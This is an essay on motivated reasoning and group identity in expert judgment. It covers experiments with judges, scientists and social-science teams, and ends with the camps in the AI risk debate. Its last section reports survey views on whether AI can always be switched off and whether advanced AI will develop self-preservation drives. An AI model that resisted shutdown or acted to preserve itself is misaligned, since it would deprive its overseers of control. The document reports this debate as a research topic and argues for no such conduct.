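Thaler's method depends on people reporting their medians correctly. Some may have reported an average instead, which can differ from the median when beliefs are lopsided, but the results were similar for people whose stated ranges were symmetrical. It is harder to rule out that the message made people reconsider a hasty guess. They may then have remembered more facts that favour their party and reasonably come to trust a message that agreed with those facts. Thaler found that people spent no longer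 on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) than on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but this is only indirect evidence against that explanation.

The method also detects what people want to believe, but not why. Participants were biased towards messages saying they had done well on the quiz, which is a wish about themselves rather than a group. A Democrat may likewise hope that crime fell under Obama because they admire him, regardless of what their friends think. The experiment is therefore good evidence of politically motivated reasoning, but weaker evidence that people reason this way to stay in line with a group.

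Thaler found a clear bias, while Tappin and colleagues found almost none in their experiments. This may be because Thaler used more heated topics, and his messages contained no information that could have outweighed a preference. He argues that people with this bias still respond to evidence, and that precise evidence would bring them closer together. If so, the bias should matter most where evidence is weak, as it tends to be when experts assess a risk with no history.

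### Do people believe their own answers?

Some survey answers may express loyalty instead of belief. A person who says that crime rose under a president they dislike may be expressing that dislike more than a belief about crime. Researchers call this expressive responding, and paying people for accuracy doesn't always prevent it. Thaler cites 2020 work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which people gave up money to make a political statement.

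Thaler tested whether participants were only cheering for their party by asking half of them to answer each question again after seeing the message. People who were only cheering would already have done so in their first answer and would have no reason to move further in the same direction. But participants followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, apparently because they trusted them more. Cheering is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although a very determined partisan could cheer again at each new question.

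An expert can give a panel the number that colleagues expect to hear while privately holding a different estimate. Anyone who uses that number in a risk model will be misled whether or not the expert believes it. But if the expert's private estimate was sound, persuading the expert to weigh evidence more fairly will not help.

### What would show identity protection in an expert?

A convincing study would have to meet at least these conditions:

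1. The researchers record the expert's probability for the claim, and their trust in the source, before revealing the result.
2. They change what the result means for the expert's group without changing the quality of the evidence or how surprising it should be. They can do this by varying the stakes, as in the geoengineering experiment, or by using messages that carry no information, as Thaler did.
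3. They identify the group whose good opinion the expert values, and show that the bias depends on ties to that group. Otherwise the expert may just be attached to a favourite theory, which would be myside bias without identity protection.
4. They measure how far the expert's probability moves, in private and with a reward for accuracy. A low rating of a study isn't enough, and neither is an estimate given in front of colleagues.
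5. They collect enough judgments from the same person to distinguish a pattern from chance, including some on questions in which the group has no stake.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Thaler's participants each judged about nine political messages, and his estimate is precise only because it averages over nearly 900 people. If ten specialists each answered a few questions, their answers could show a large gap between two schools of thought but would be very unlikely to show which of the ten, if any, were protecting an identity.

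## Does professional training protect experts?

The studies of numerate Americans included too few scientists to show whether being a scientist makes a difference. A numeracy score is also a poor measure of professional experience, because someone can answer nine questions about percentages correctly without ever having had a job that regularly required them to decide which laboratory results or legal claims to believe.

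According to the professional judgment hypothesis, professional training protects experts from identity-protective cognition, but only on the kinds of problems they trained for. A toxicologist would judge evidence about a pesticide on its merits, yet be as partisan as anyone else about gun control. If so, experiments on the public are a poor guide to how experts reason at work.

### What training changes

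The hypothesis draws on Howard Margolis, who tried to explain in his 1996 book *Dealing with Risk* why experts and the public disagree about environmental dangers. Psychologists often describe good judgment as careful thought overruling a quick first impression. Margolis argued that experts also have better first impressions, because training changes what they notice.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, illustrate experts' use of pattern recognition with several professions. Strong chess players do better mainly because they recognise promising positions from thousands of hours of experience, not because they calculate more moves ahead. A doctor matches a patient's symptoms to patterns of disease to identify a few possible diagnoses, then orders tests to decide between them. The last step takes careful reasoning, but a doctor who never thinks of the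 right disease won't order the test for it. Doctors improve these patterns by later finding out which diagnoses were correct.

Professional training could protect experts because group loyalty affects judgment partly by directing attention. A layperson reading about a court case connected with abortion may first notice which side the defendant helped, whereas a lawyer may notice an ambiguous word in the statute. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this trained perception "situation sense" and used it to explain why lawyers can predict the outcome of so many disputes even though formal rules often allow more than one answer.

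Margolis's account implies that training protects experts only if they find out when they are wrong. Doctors often find out, but people who estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened do not, so their first impressions may come more from their teachers than from experience.

Kahan then believed that reflective people were more prone to identity-protective cognition. In an earlier study, a large group of state judges had averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, nearly twice the public's average, so his theory also gave a reason to expect judges to be more biased than the public. Testing judges could therefore help decide between two theories that made opposite predictions.

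### Two legal cases with the facts switched

Kahan and colleagues recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone imagined being a judge and ruled on two cases, each of which depended on the meaning of an ambiguous law.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border. The law prohibited "depositing" junk or debris there, and participants had to decide whether the containers counted. Half read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, and half that they were construction workers who would drink the water while building a border fence.

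In the other case, a police officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant secretly belonged to a group on the opposite side of the abortion debate. The officer knew the information was confidential but said he hadn't known disclosing it was a crime. Participants had to decide whether a law against "knowingly" violating the ban on disclosure applied to someone unaware of the ban. In one version the centre provided information about abortion services, and in the other it was a religious centre that counselled women on alternatives.

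The researchers, a group of lawyers and one judge, considered these details legally irrelevant, so a person whose verdict changed with the details would be responding to something outside the law. After the cases, participants answered four questions about their cultural worldviews.

Members of the public decided in line with those worldviews. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the fence builders had. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% found against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. Lawyers with either worldview, by contrast, ruled against the aid workers more often than the fence builders (40% versus 33% of the time for hierarchical individualists, and 33% versus 25% for egalitarian communitarians).

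The next table combines the two cases. It gives the researchers' estimates, with 95% margins of error, of how much more likely people with fairly pronounced worldviews were to find a violation when that verdict suited their side.

| Group | Effect of a welcome verdict |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 points (±6) |
| Law students | 12 points (±14) |
| Lawyers | 2 points (±14) |
| Judges | −5 points (±12) |

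The negative figure means that judges leaned slightly against their own side, though by no more than chance could explain.

The study's evidence about judges is fairly strong. It rules out a bias as large as the public's, and the researchers calculate that the results are 20 times as probable if judges have no bias as if they have a bias of 10 points. For a bias of 5 points, the ratio is only 2.7. The corresponding ratios for lawyers are about 2 and 1, so their results can't distinguish no bias from a bias of 5 points and don't prove that legal training removes the bias.

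The students' results are even less clear, since statistically they could have been unaffected or as biased as the public. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan says that the switched facts divided them, which is likely but not certain. The study is weak evidence that protection builds up with training. Estimated bias fell from the public to students to lawyers, but the gap between students and lawyers is about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 20. The study also compared different people at one time, and those who go on to practise law may have been more impartial to begin with.

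### How hard were the cases?

Most lawyers and judges agreed that the water containers were not debris and that the police officer had broken the law. Between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation by the officer, whatever their worldview and whichever version they read, while members of the public split almost evenly.

The hypothesis predicts this agreement, since trained people should see the same features in a case and draw the same conclusion. But when nearly everyone in a profession recognises an answer, personal values have little room to affect the verdict. The water case left more room for values, and lawyers' worldviews still didn't matter in the predicted way, but even there a clear majority agreed. The results are therefore weaker evidence about questions on which a profession has no shared answer.

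The researchers chose cases of this kind deliberately. They distinguish values external to the law, such as sympathy for one side of the abortion debate, from values that belong to legal reasoning itself. American antitrust law, for example, prohibits "restraint of trade", and judges need a theory of the law's purpose to apply it. Justice William Douglas wanted to keep economic power dispersed, while Robert Bork wanted to protect consumers' welfare. Each theory fitted its supporter's politics, but Kahan and colleagues regard the dispute as ordinary legal argument. They object to many earlier studies of judges for counting such disagreements as political bias, and for relying on cases that reached court, which tend to be those on which judges would disagree.

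The experiment's design is a reasonable way to isolate illegitimate influences, but it leaves out disputes like the one between Douglas and Bork, in which each side has a recognised professional argument. In a field divided into schools, the important disagreements are often of this kind, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a person accepts an argument on its merits or out of loyalty.

In a 1999 study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, judges and law students read social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, existing opinions predicted whether they would treat the research as decisive in ruling on the penalty's constitutionality. On the narrower question of whether a court should admit the research as evidence, opinions predicted the students' answers but not the judges'. Kahan and colleagues point out that constitutionality also depends on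 moral questions, so the first result doesn't prove bias. The study does suggest that professionals agree more easily on a technical ruling than on the larger issue behind it.

### Why did judges agree about statutes but not about the climate?

The participants also rated the seriousness of risks to society. Judges and lawyers divided by worldview over global warming and the legalisation of marijuana, much as the public did. The researchers conclude that professional judgment works only within a person's own field. Legal training teaches people what matters in a statute but gives them no such experience with climate data, so they rely on the same cues as everyone else when judging climate risks.

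The comparison is imperfect because the two tasks differed in method as well as subject. The legal cases tested whether people would judge the same facts differently when their side's interests changed, while the risk questions, like the 2004 survey on worldviews, only recorded opinions. To show that judges lose their impartiality outside the law, researchers would need to give them an experiment on a subject such as climate change that varies which result favors their side.

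Another possible explanation is that judges were impartial because they were reminded to be, not because training had changed their perception. In experiments on myside bias, explicit instructions to set opinions aside helped where subtler prompts failed. Judges have such an instruction in any legal problem, because their job requires them to ignore whether they like the defendant. Cases about border fences and abortion might even have reminded them that neutrality was at stake. If these reminders explain the result, judges might also be impartial on other subjects when someone asks them to be.

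The researchers considered whether the daily practice of neutrality, rather than legal training, explained the resistance to bias. If it did, lawyers should have shown the bias and judges should not have. Neither group clearly showed bias, which favours training as the explanation, but the estimated difference between them was 8 points with a margin of error of 19, so experience as a judge could still add some protection.

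Judges who resist political loyalties can still respond to other things about a defendant. Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked judges in 2015 whether a defendant had shown a medical need for marijuana. More judges accepted the claim of a married accountant with three children than that of an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his former girlfriend. Judges of different political views reacted alike. Kahan and colleagues object that the accountant had painful bone cancer and the teenager had occasional mild seizures, a difference that mattered under the law in question.

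### A field divided over telepathy

By contrast, a survey in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that researchers on opposite sides of a dispute over extrasensory perception rated research reports more highly when the results agreed with what they already believed. A laboratory experiment in the same paper found this tendency among advanced graduate students in the sciences, and its size depended on how strong their beliefs were.

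A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), describes the survey in more detail. Koehler took names from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment and answered nine questions about it on a seven-point scale. The reports described either careful or poor methods of randomising the trials, separating the sender from the receiver and keeping the judges unaware of the right answers. Koehler also varied whether the experiment had found evidence of telepathy, so scientists read about the same methods with either a welcome or an unwelcome result.

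Both sides preferred the welcome result, and the effect was larger among the sceptics. Kahan calls it "substantially more dramatic" for them, but according to the blog post the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. If the replies were spread evenly over the four versions of the report, only about ten sceptics judged each version. The survey is decent evidence that both groups judged methods partly by results, but weak evidence that sceptics did so more.

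A larger effect among sceptics wouldn't necessarily mean greater bias, either, because the unwelcome result was probably more surprising to them. A parapsychologist can accept a negative result fairly easily, since a real but weak psychic effect could fail to appear in one experiment.

Kahan acknowledges that researchers normally read Koehler's study as showing confirmation bias, because Koehler varied how the result fitted people's beliefs and not what it meant for their standing. He suggests that the distinction may matter less here, because these scientists had spent so much time and energy promoting or attacking claims about telepathy that their position was part of belonging to one group or the other. That makes it plausible that group loyalty affected their judgments, but it doesn't separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of belief.

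Blind ratings would help to measure such a bias. *Of preferences and priors* describes four experiments, with 4,010 participants, in which some people judged a politically relevant study before learning its result. Their ratings served as an impartial baseline for the ratings of people who already knew the result. Partisans' preferences and prior beliefs separately biased their ratings. The participants were not experts, but the method would suit a divided field. Koehler had sent some parapsychologists reports without results, and their ratings could serve as a similar baseline. The sceptics received no such reports, so we don't know how they would have rated the methods blind.

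### Why telepathy is the closer comparison

Although the judges had different worldviews, they had learned the same rules and agreed that a defendant's cause shouldn't affect the meaning of a statute. Their training gave them all the same reason to disregard their loyalties to hierarchy or equality, which came from outside the law.

In the dispute over telepathy, the groups formed around the disputed claim itself. They belonged to different organisations and expected experiments to go wrong in different ways. A student taught by sceptics might learn that a positive result usually meant information had leaked from sender to receiver, while one taught by parapsychologists might learn that a negative result usually meant the test was insensitive. Both would be recognising patterns, as Margolis describes, and would feel that they were using their expertise.

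Most scientific fields that split into schools are more like the dispute over parapsychology than like the judiciary, though few are so polarised. Many scientists reject parapsychology's central claim altogether, whereas rival schools elsewhere usually accept many of the same facts. Koehler also recruited through organisations devoted to the dispute, whose members probably cared about it more than other scientists would. The size of the effect he found may not apply to milder disagreements.

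There is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to telepathy. *Publication Prejudices*, an experiment on peer review, asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but had positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective. Unlike the judges, they also agreed poorly with one another about quality, although scientists are trained to assess methods. Like Koehler's survey, though, the experiment doesn't separate loyalty from prior belief.

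### What do surveys of scientists show?

Surveys are less direct evidence because they record only opinions. Kahan's post for the Cultural Cognition Project cites three. In 1995, Paul Slovic, Torbjörn Malmfors and colleagues compared expert and lay judgments of chemical risks in Canada. In 2015, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook studied beliefs about global warming among citizens, scientists and policy advisers. The same year, J. S. Carlton and colleagues examined whether the consensus on climate change extends beyond climate scientists.

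The surveys found some correlation between scientists' views of contested risks and their political or cultural outlook, but a much weaker one than in the public. Protection from scientific training could explain the difference, but so could scientists' greater knowledge of the evidence. The correlation could also be weaker because nearly all scientists agree, which leaves few differences of opinion for politics to explain. If scientists vary less in their politics than the public does, that would also make the correlation look weaker.

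Only the survey of toxicologists asked scientists about risks within their own specialty. The climate surveys mostly cover scientists who work on other subjects, and their results pose a problem for the strict form of the professional judgment hypothesis. If training protected experts only within their own field, scientists outside climate research should have been about as divided over climate change as judges were, but they were less divided than the public. Perhaps scientific training helps with neighbouring subjects in a way that legal training doesn't, or perhaps scientists are more willing to trust a consensus reached by other scientists. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations, and correlations with politics don't measure loyalty to an employer or a school of thought.

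### Kahan's two predictions for scientists

Kahan draws two conflicting predictions from this evidence and doesn't choose between them. One, which extends the result for judges, is that scientists would divide along political lines on questions outside their field but agree on questions within it, because they share trained habits of judgment.

The other prediction, which follows from Koehler's survey, is that training wouldn't protect scientists from bias about a claim they must now accept to be respected in their field. They would judge the evidence about it much as partisans judge evidence about gun control.

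Specialists can agree because they share an ability to recognise good evidence or because they face the same pressure to reach one conclusion, so their agreement can't show which prediction is right.

Both predictions could also be correct, but for different claims. Training may protect people from the loyalties they bring to a profession while giving them new ones. A climate scientist who ignores party politics when reading a temperature record might still be reluctant to accept a result that discredits a method a research group has built its reputation on.

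Kahan and colleagues think their experiment on judges gives some reason to doubt that climate scientists are politically biased in their own work. They add that "discount does not mean dismiss", and that direct studies of the scientists would be stronger evidence. Their interpretation is fair for political bias, but the experiment offers much less reassurance about loyalty to a school of thought, since no school of legal thought had a stake in either of its cases.

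More recent evidence bears mainly on the second prediction. *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* describes an experiment in which people with a background in psychology rated the abstract of a parapsychology study. Those whose beliefs and experiences were more sympathetic to parapsychology rated the abstract more favourably. Training in psychology evidently hadn't given them a common standard for this kind of evidence. But this correlation between belief and judgment doesn't show that anyone was protecting their place in a group.

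Kahan proposes testing scientists inside and outside their fields, with and without pressure to affirm the beliefs that define their profession. For example, researchers could give climate scientists three switched-result studies: one on gun control, one on a routine technical question in climate science, and one on a claim central to their school. If training protects people throughout their field, only the gun-control study should divide them by loyalty. If training fails where professional identity is at stake, the study on the central claim should produce bias too. Bias on the central claim would be the hardest to interpret, because members of a school have usually seen the most evidence for that claim.

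## Do researchers' political views change the numbers they produce?

The judges, and the scientists in Koehler's telepathy survey, assessed material that somebody else had prepared. Experts who estimate a risk often also choose the data, decide what to count and pick a statistical model, and each choice can change the estimate. Their preferences could influence any of these choices, even if they interpret the final result fairly.

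### One question, 1,253 answers

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) made these choices visible in an experiment reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They gave the same data to 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, working in 71 teams of one to three. Every team tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care, housing and unemployment benefits. The teams first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect in 17 European countries, then extended the analysis however they thought best.

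The teams submitted 1,253 models. To compare them, the organisers calculated how much each one implied support for social programmes would change if immigrants' share of the population rose by one percentage point. In a tenth of the estimates, support fell by at least 7.1 points, and in another tenth it rose by at least 5.2 points. More than half of the models showed no clear effect.

Nate Breznau and colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain the variation. Four years later, Breznau and the Harvard economist George Borjas reached a different conclusion from the same data.

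Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used a question that the researchers had answered before doing any analysis. It asked whether their country should relax its immigration laws or make them tougher. On a seven-point scale, nearly half chose one of the two answers most in favour of relaxing the laws. Only 7.7% chose the second or third toughest answer, and nobody chose the toughest.

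Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws. Because so few people wanted tougher laws, a team with even one such member was generally classed as anti-immigration. The table gives their results, with effects shown as the percentage-point change in support for each extra point of immigration. The adjusted figures account for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline.

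| Type of team | Teams | Average effect | Adjusted difference from moderate teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | – |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 |

The pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 3.3 points before adjustment and by 8.5 points after it (standard error 3.1, p = 0.008). The adjusted gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of all the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. The evidence was weaker when Borjas and Breznau used each team's average answer on the scale instead of sorting teams into three types. Moving from one end of the scale to the other raised the estimate by 5.4 points (standard error 2.9), just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

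### Was it what they believed or what they wanted?

The experiment offered an unusual chance to separate researchers' beliefs from their policy preferences. The researchers had also said whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes, and their answers had almost no relation to their views on immigration law (a correlation of −0.08). According to the supplement to Borjas and Breznau's article, these expectations didn't significantly predict the estimates, and adjusting for them left the association between policy views and estimates unchanged. So if that association is real, confirmation bias in Kahan's sense is unlikely to explain it.

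It is less clear which answer the researchers wanted, because nobody asked them. Borjas and Breznau assume that people who favour immigration would like to find that it strengthens support for social programmes, which the two treat as a sign of social cohesion. But a reader commenting on the newsletter article *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken that support. They would welcome the opposite result, though there may have been few libertarians among the participants.

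### How could a view reach the estimate?

The 2022 analysis compared teams with different views while holding their modelling choices constant. Borjas and Breznau object that a researcher's views would influence the result through those choices. Similarly, a study of whether parents' wealth improves children's exam results would miss part of the effect if it compared only children at the same school, since wealth helps parents choose the school.

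They traced much of the gap to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different social programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

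None of these decisions mattered much alone. The teams used 58 combinations of them, and Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate from each combination. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. On average, the combinations that the two types of team chose differed by 5.8 points, or 68% of the 8.5-point gap. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54%.

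These percentages probably overstate how much the five decisions explain. If only one team used a particular combination of them, the average for that combination is that team's own result, which also reflects everything else the team did. With 58 combinations spread over 71 teams, this could easily have happened often.

The data also don't show how teams arrived at their models. Some may have tried several and kept the one they liked. Borjas and Breznau suggest a more innocent process, in which researchers with limited time stop looking once they find an appealing result that makes a good story. Kahan proposed a similar process for the gun-control table, in which people checked their first impression only if they disliked it. In both cases, each step might be competent and honest, and the bias would come from when people stop.

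### Peers preferred the moderates' models

Four or five other participants rated each model's design without knowing whose it was or what result it had produced. On a standardised scale, where 0 is roughly average, moderate teams' designs scored 0.35, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' −0.33. The differences remained after adjustment for skill, experience and discipline.

The pro-immigration teams' models received the lowest ratings, but lack of skill is an unlikely reason. These teams had the most experience with the topic, and their statistical skill was about half a standard deviation above that of the anti-immigration teams.

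Low ratings don't prove that the models were bad, because all the raters had just reproduced a conventional study that found no effect and may have marked down anything that departed from it. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional model might be closer to the truth. But the ratings do suggest that people with strong views made more unusual choices, and that colleagues could notice this without seeing the results.

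### The case of the four missing teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. They point out that a simple comparison shows no clear relation between teams' views and their estimates, and that the association becomes significant only after adjustment for the researchers' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau had reported this themselves, and they defend the adjustment, arguing that disciplines differ in both their politics and their methods.

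An adjustment can reveal an association that a simple comparison hides, which statisticians call suppression. Imagine twelve teams from two disciplines, with estimates in percentage points:

| | Pro-immigration teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline A | 4 teams, each finding −2 | 2 teams, each finding −4 |
| Discipline B | 2 teams, each finding +4 | 4 teams, each finding +2 |

Within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 2 points higher. Yet across both disciplines, the pro-immigration teams and the others both average 0, because most pro-immigration teams belong to the discipline whose methods give lower numbers. Adjusting for discipline would be correct in this case. Auspurg and Brüderl reply that such patterns are rare and more often mean that the statistical model is wrong, so anyone who relies on one needs a good reason to expect it. They think Borjas and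 Breznau never explained why discipline should hide the effect of politics.

Their second objection is to how Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into disciplinary categories. The adjustment compares teams only within a category, so a team alone in its category contributes nothing to the estimated effect of politics. Four such teams ran 80 models between them, and their results contradicted the hypothesis of political bias. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

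Borjas and Breznau had also measured the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 article. Returning to the earlier choices also made the effect indistinguishable from zero. Of the 84 models Auspurg and Brüderl estimated, 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau had run a similar but larger check, with 883 models, and found an effect in 88% of them. This conflicts less with Auspurg and Brüderl's figures than it seems to. The 883 models combined options already used in Borjas and Breznau's article, so they show that the result survives changes within one general approach, whereas Auspurg and Brüderl changed the approach itself. Borjas and Breznau also set a lenient standard, counting any result with a p-value below 0.10. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog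 Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, criticises them for this but notes that Auspurg and Brüderl used the same threshold. It adds that a table in Borjas and Breznau's later reply stars results as significant at 0.20.

In that reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that they made a coding error and say that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. They say they acknowledged the small sample from the start. In another version of the reply, they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, and they take this as a sign that the critics may be biased too. But people tend to recheck studies they already doubt, and the critics' record doesn't affect whether four teams dropped out of the comparison. There is no sign so far that *Science Advances*, which published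 the 2026 article, has corrected or retracted it.

The critics have the stronger case. Sorting teams into narrow categories may be defensible, but a finding that disappears when four of the 71 teams are counted is weak evidence for a general claim about researchers. The experiment also doesn't show that politics had no influence. It had only nine anti-immigration teams, and some participants may have been reluctant to tell the organisers they wanted tougher laws, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

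### Economists and the names they trust

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) predicted economists' politics from the language of their articles and compared the predictions with the economists' published estimates on subjects such as the minimum wage and job training. Economists predicted to be liberal tended to report estimates that favour government intervention, while those predicted to be conservative tended to report estimates that favour free markets. The researchers could not rule out other explanations. For example, an economist who repeatedly finds that minimum wages do little harm may become more liberal as a result.

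Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what each expert sees. In 1975, Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that one described the activists as better off psychologically than other students, and the other described them as worse off. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists were better off. More recently, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study on majority-minority relations more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

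Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements about economics. As they explain in a summary for Evonomics, everyone read the same statements, but participants were randomly shown the name of a mainstream economist, the name of an economist with a different outlook, or no name. Agreement fell when the mainstream name was replaced or removed, although 82% of participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

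Trusting a name isn't always bias, because a respected economist's endorsement is some evidence that a claim is true, especially for a reader who doesn't know the subject. If that were the whole explanation, specialists should rely on the name less, but Javdani and Chang found that it affected them about as much as it affected other economists. The size of the effect also depended on participants' own politics, which suggests that more than reputation was involved. Javdani and Chang report both political bias and deference to authority, and deference better explains why agreement dropped when no name was given. The experiment measured agreement with fairly general claims, so it doesn't show whether an economist's estimate of unemployment, for example, would shift in the same way.

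### Forecasts that came due

None of these studies could show whose answers were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' accuracy by asking for forecasts and comparing them with what later happened. From the 1980s onwards, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, as he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They answered questions both inside and outside their specialties, such as how likely a government was to lose power or an economy to grow faster.

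On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Some knowledge helped, since they beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields.

Whether experts were on the left or the right made little difference to the accuracy of their forecasts, but their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place people between two types, named after an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain events with one big idea and are confident in it, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate. Moderates also did somewhat better than people with extreme views, and the worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme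 views making long-range predictions about their own specialty. Knowing a subject well improved foxes' forecasts a little but could make hedgehogs' long-range forecasts worse, apparently because hedgehogs used their knowledge to build a more convincing case for what they already expected.

Tetlock also tested how experts responded to being wrong. Some had estimated in advance how probable an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how probable if a rival view was. From the ratio of these two estimates, the likelihood ratio, Tetlock could calculate how much each expert should change their mind. When events favoured the rival view, experts changed their minds less than this, and hedgehogs fell furthest short. Many argued that they had been almost right, or right about everything except the timing. In a switched-result experiment on Soviet history, experts criticised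 the methods of an imaginary team working in the Kremlin archives more harshly when its findings contradicted their view of the past.

Tetlock's evidence is the strongest reason in this section to distrust some experts in their own field. It shows attachment to a theory, which is myside bias, but he did not measure whether the hedgehogs were also protecting their place among people who shared the theory. His results also come from politics, where outcomes depend heavily on chance and a forecaster may wait years to learn of a mistake. Specialists who get quick feedback could do much better.

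The immigration experiment is also a reason for caution whoever is right about political bias, because qualified people with identical data disagreed about whether the effect was positive, negative or absent. Anyone who had hired just one of the 71 teams would have received a few estimates with margins of error, and no indication of how much the other teams' answers differed.

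## Are the camps in the AI risk debate group identities?

The camps in the debate over AI risk resemble group identities in some ways. People have labels for their opponents, and researchers concerned with different risks use partly separate vocabularies and mostly write papers with people who share their concerns. There is much less evidence that people who changed position would lose the respect of their own side. If they would not, they would have little reason to protect their position for the group's sake.

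A position becomes a mark of membership when people use it to decide who belongs. If this has happened in the AI risk debate, the sides should have names, dense social ties, employers or funders who favour one view, and penalties for dissent. The first three are weaker evidence, because most academic specialties also have their own terms, friendships and funders. Beetle researchers, for example, have all of these but don't need to hold any particular view about beetles to be accepted. Penalties for dissent are therefore the strongest evidence, but also the hardest to observe.

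### What the camps believe

Some people worry most about catastrophe. They think companies may soon build systems more capable than people without solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also think a serious failure could be irreversible. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026, the legislators behind three American state laws on AI safety urged companies to slow down together. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they warned of a catastrophe resulting from the companies' "rush to build highly capable AI systems".

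Others prioritize the harm AI already does, for example through biased decisions, surveillance and the use of people's data without consent. They blame these harms on unequal institutions as much as on faulty software. Some argue that speculative disasters draw money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, a claim that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the "distraction argument". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

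Sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. They therefore see plans for controlling superintelligence as plans for a machine that nobody knows how to build. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the rapid advances of summer 2026, so opinion may have shifted.

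Supporters of fast development warn that delay would postpone better medicine and education, and that a country that restrains its own companies might lose its lead to a rival. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes an expert who complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions while hostile countries pulled ahead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) describes American policy as favouring innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility.

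One person can hold several of these views, and the same belief can support opposing ones. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1% of other researchers), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### Two clusters of belief

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it close to zero. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics, on how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

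The answers formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. In the other, advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
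|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
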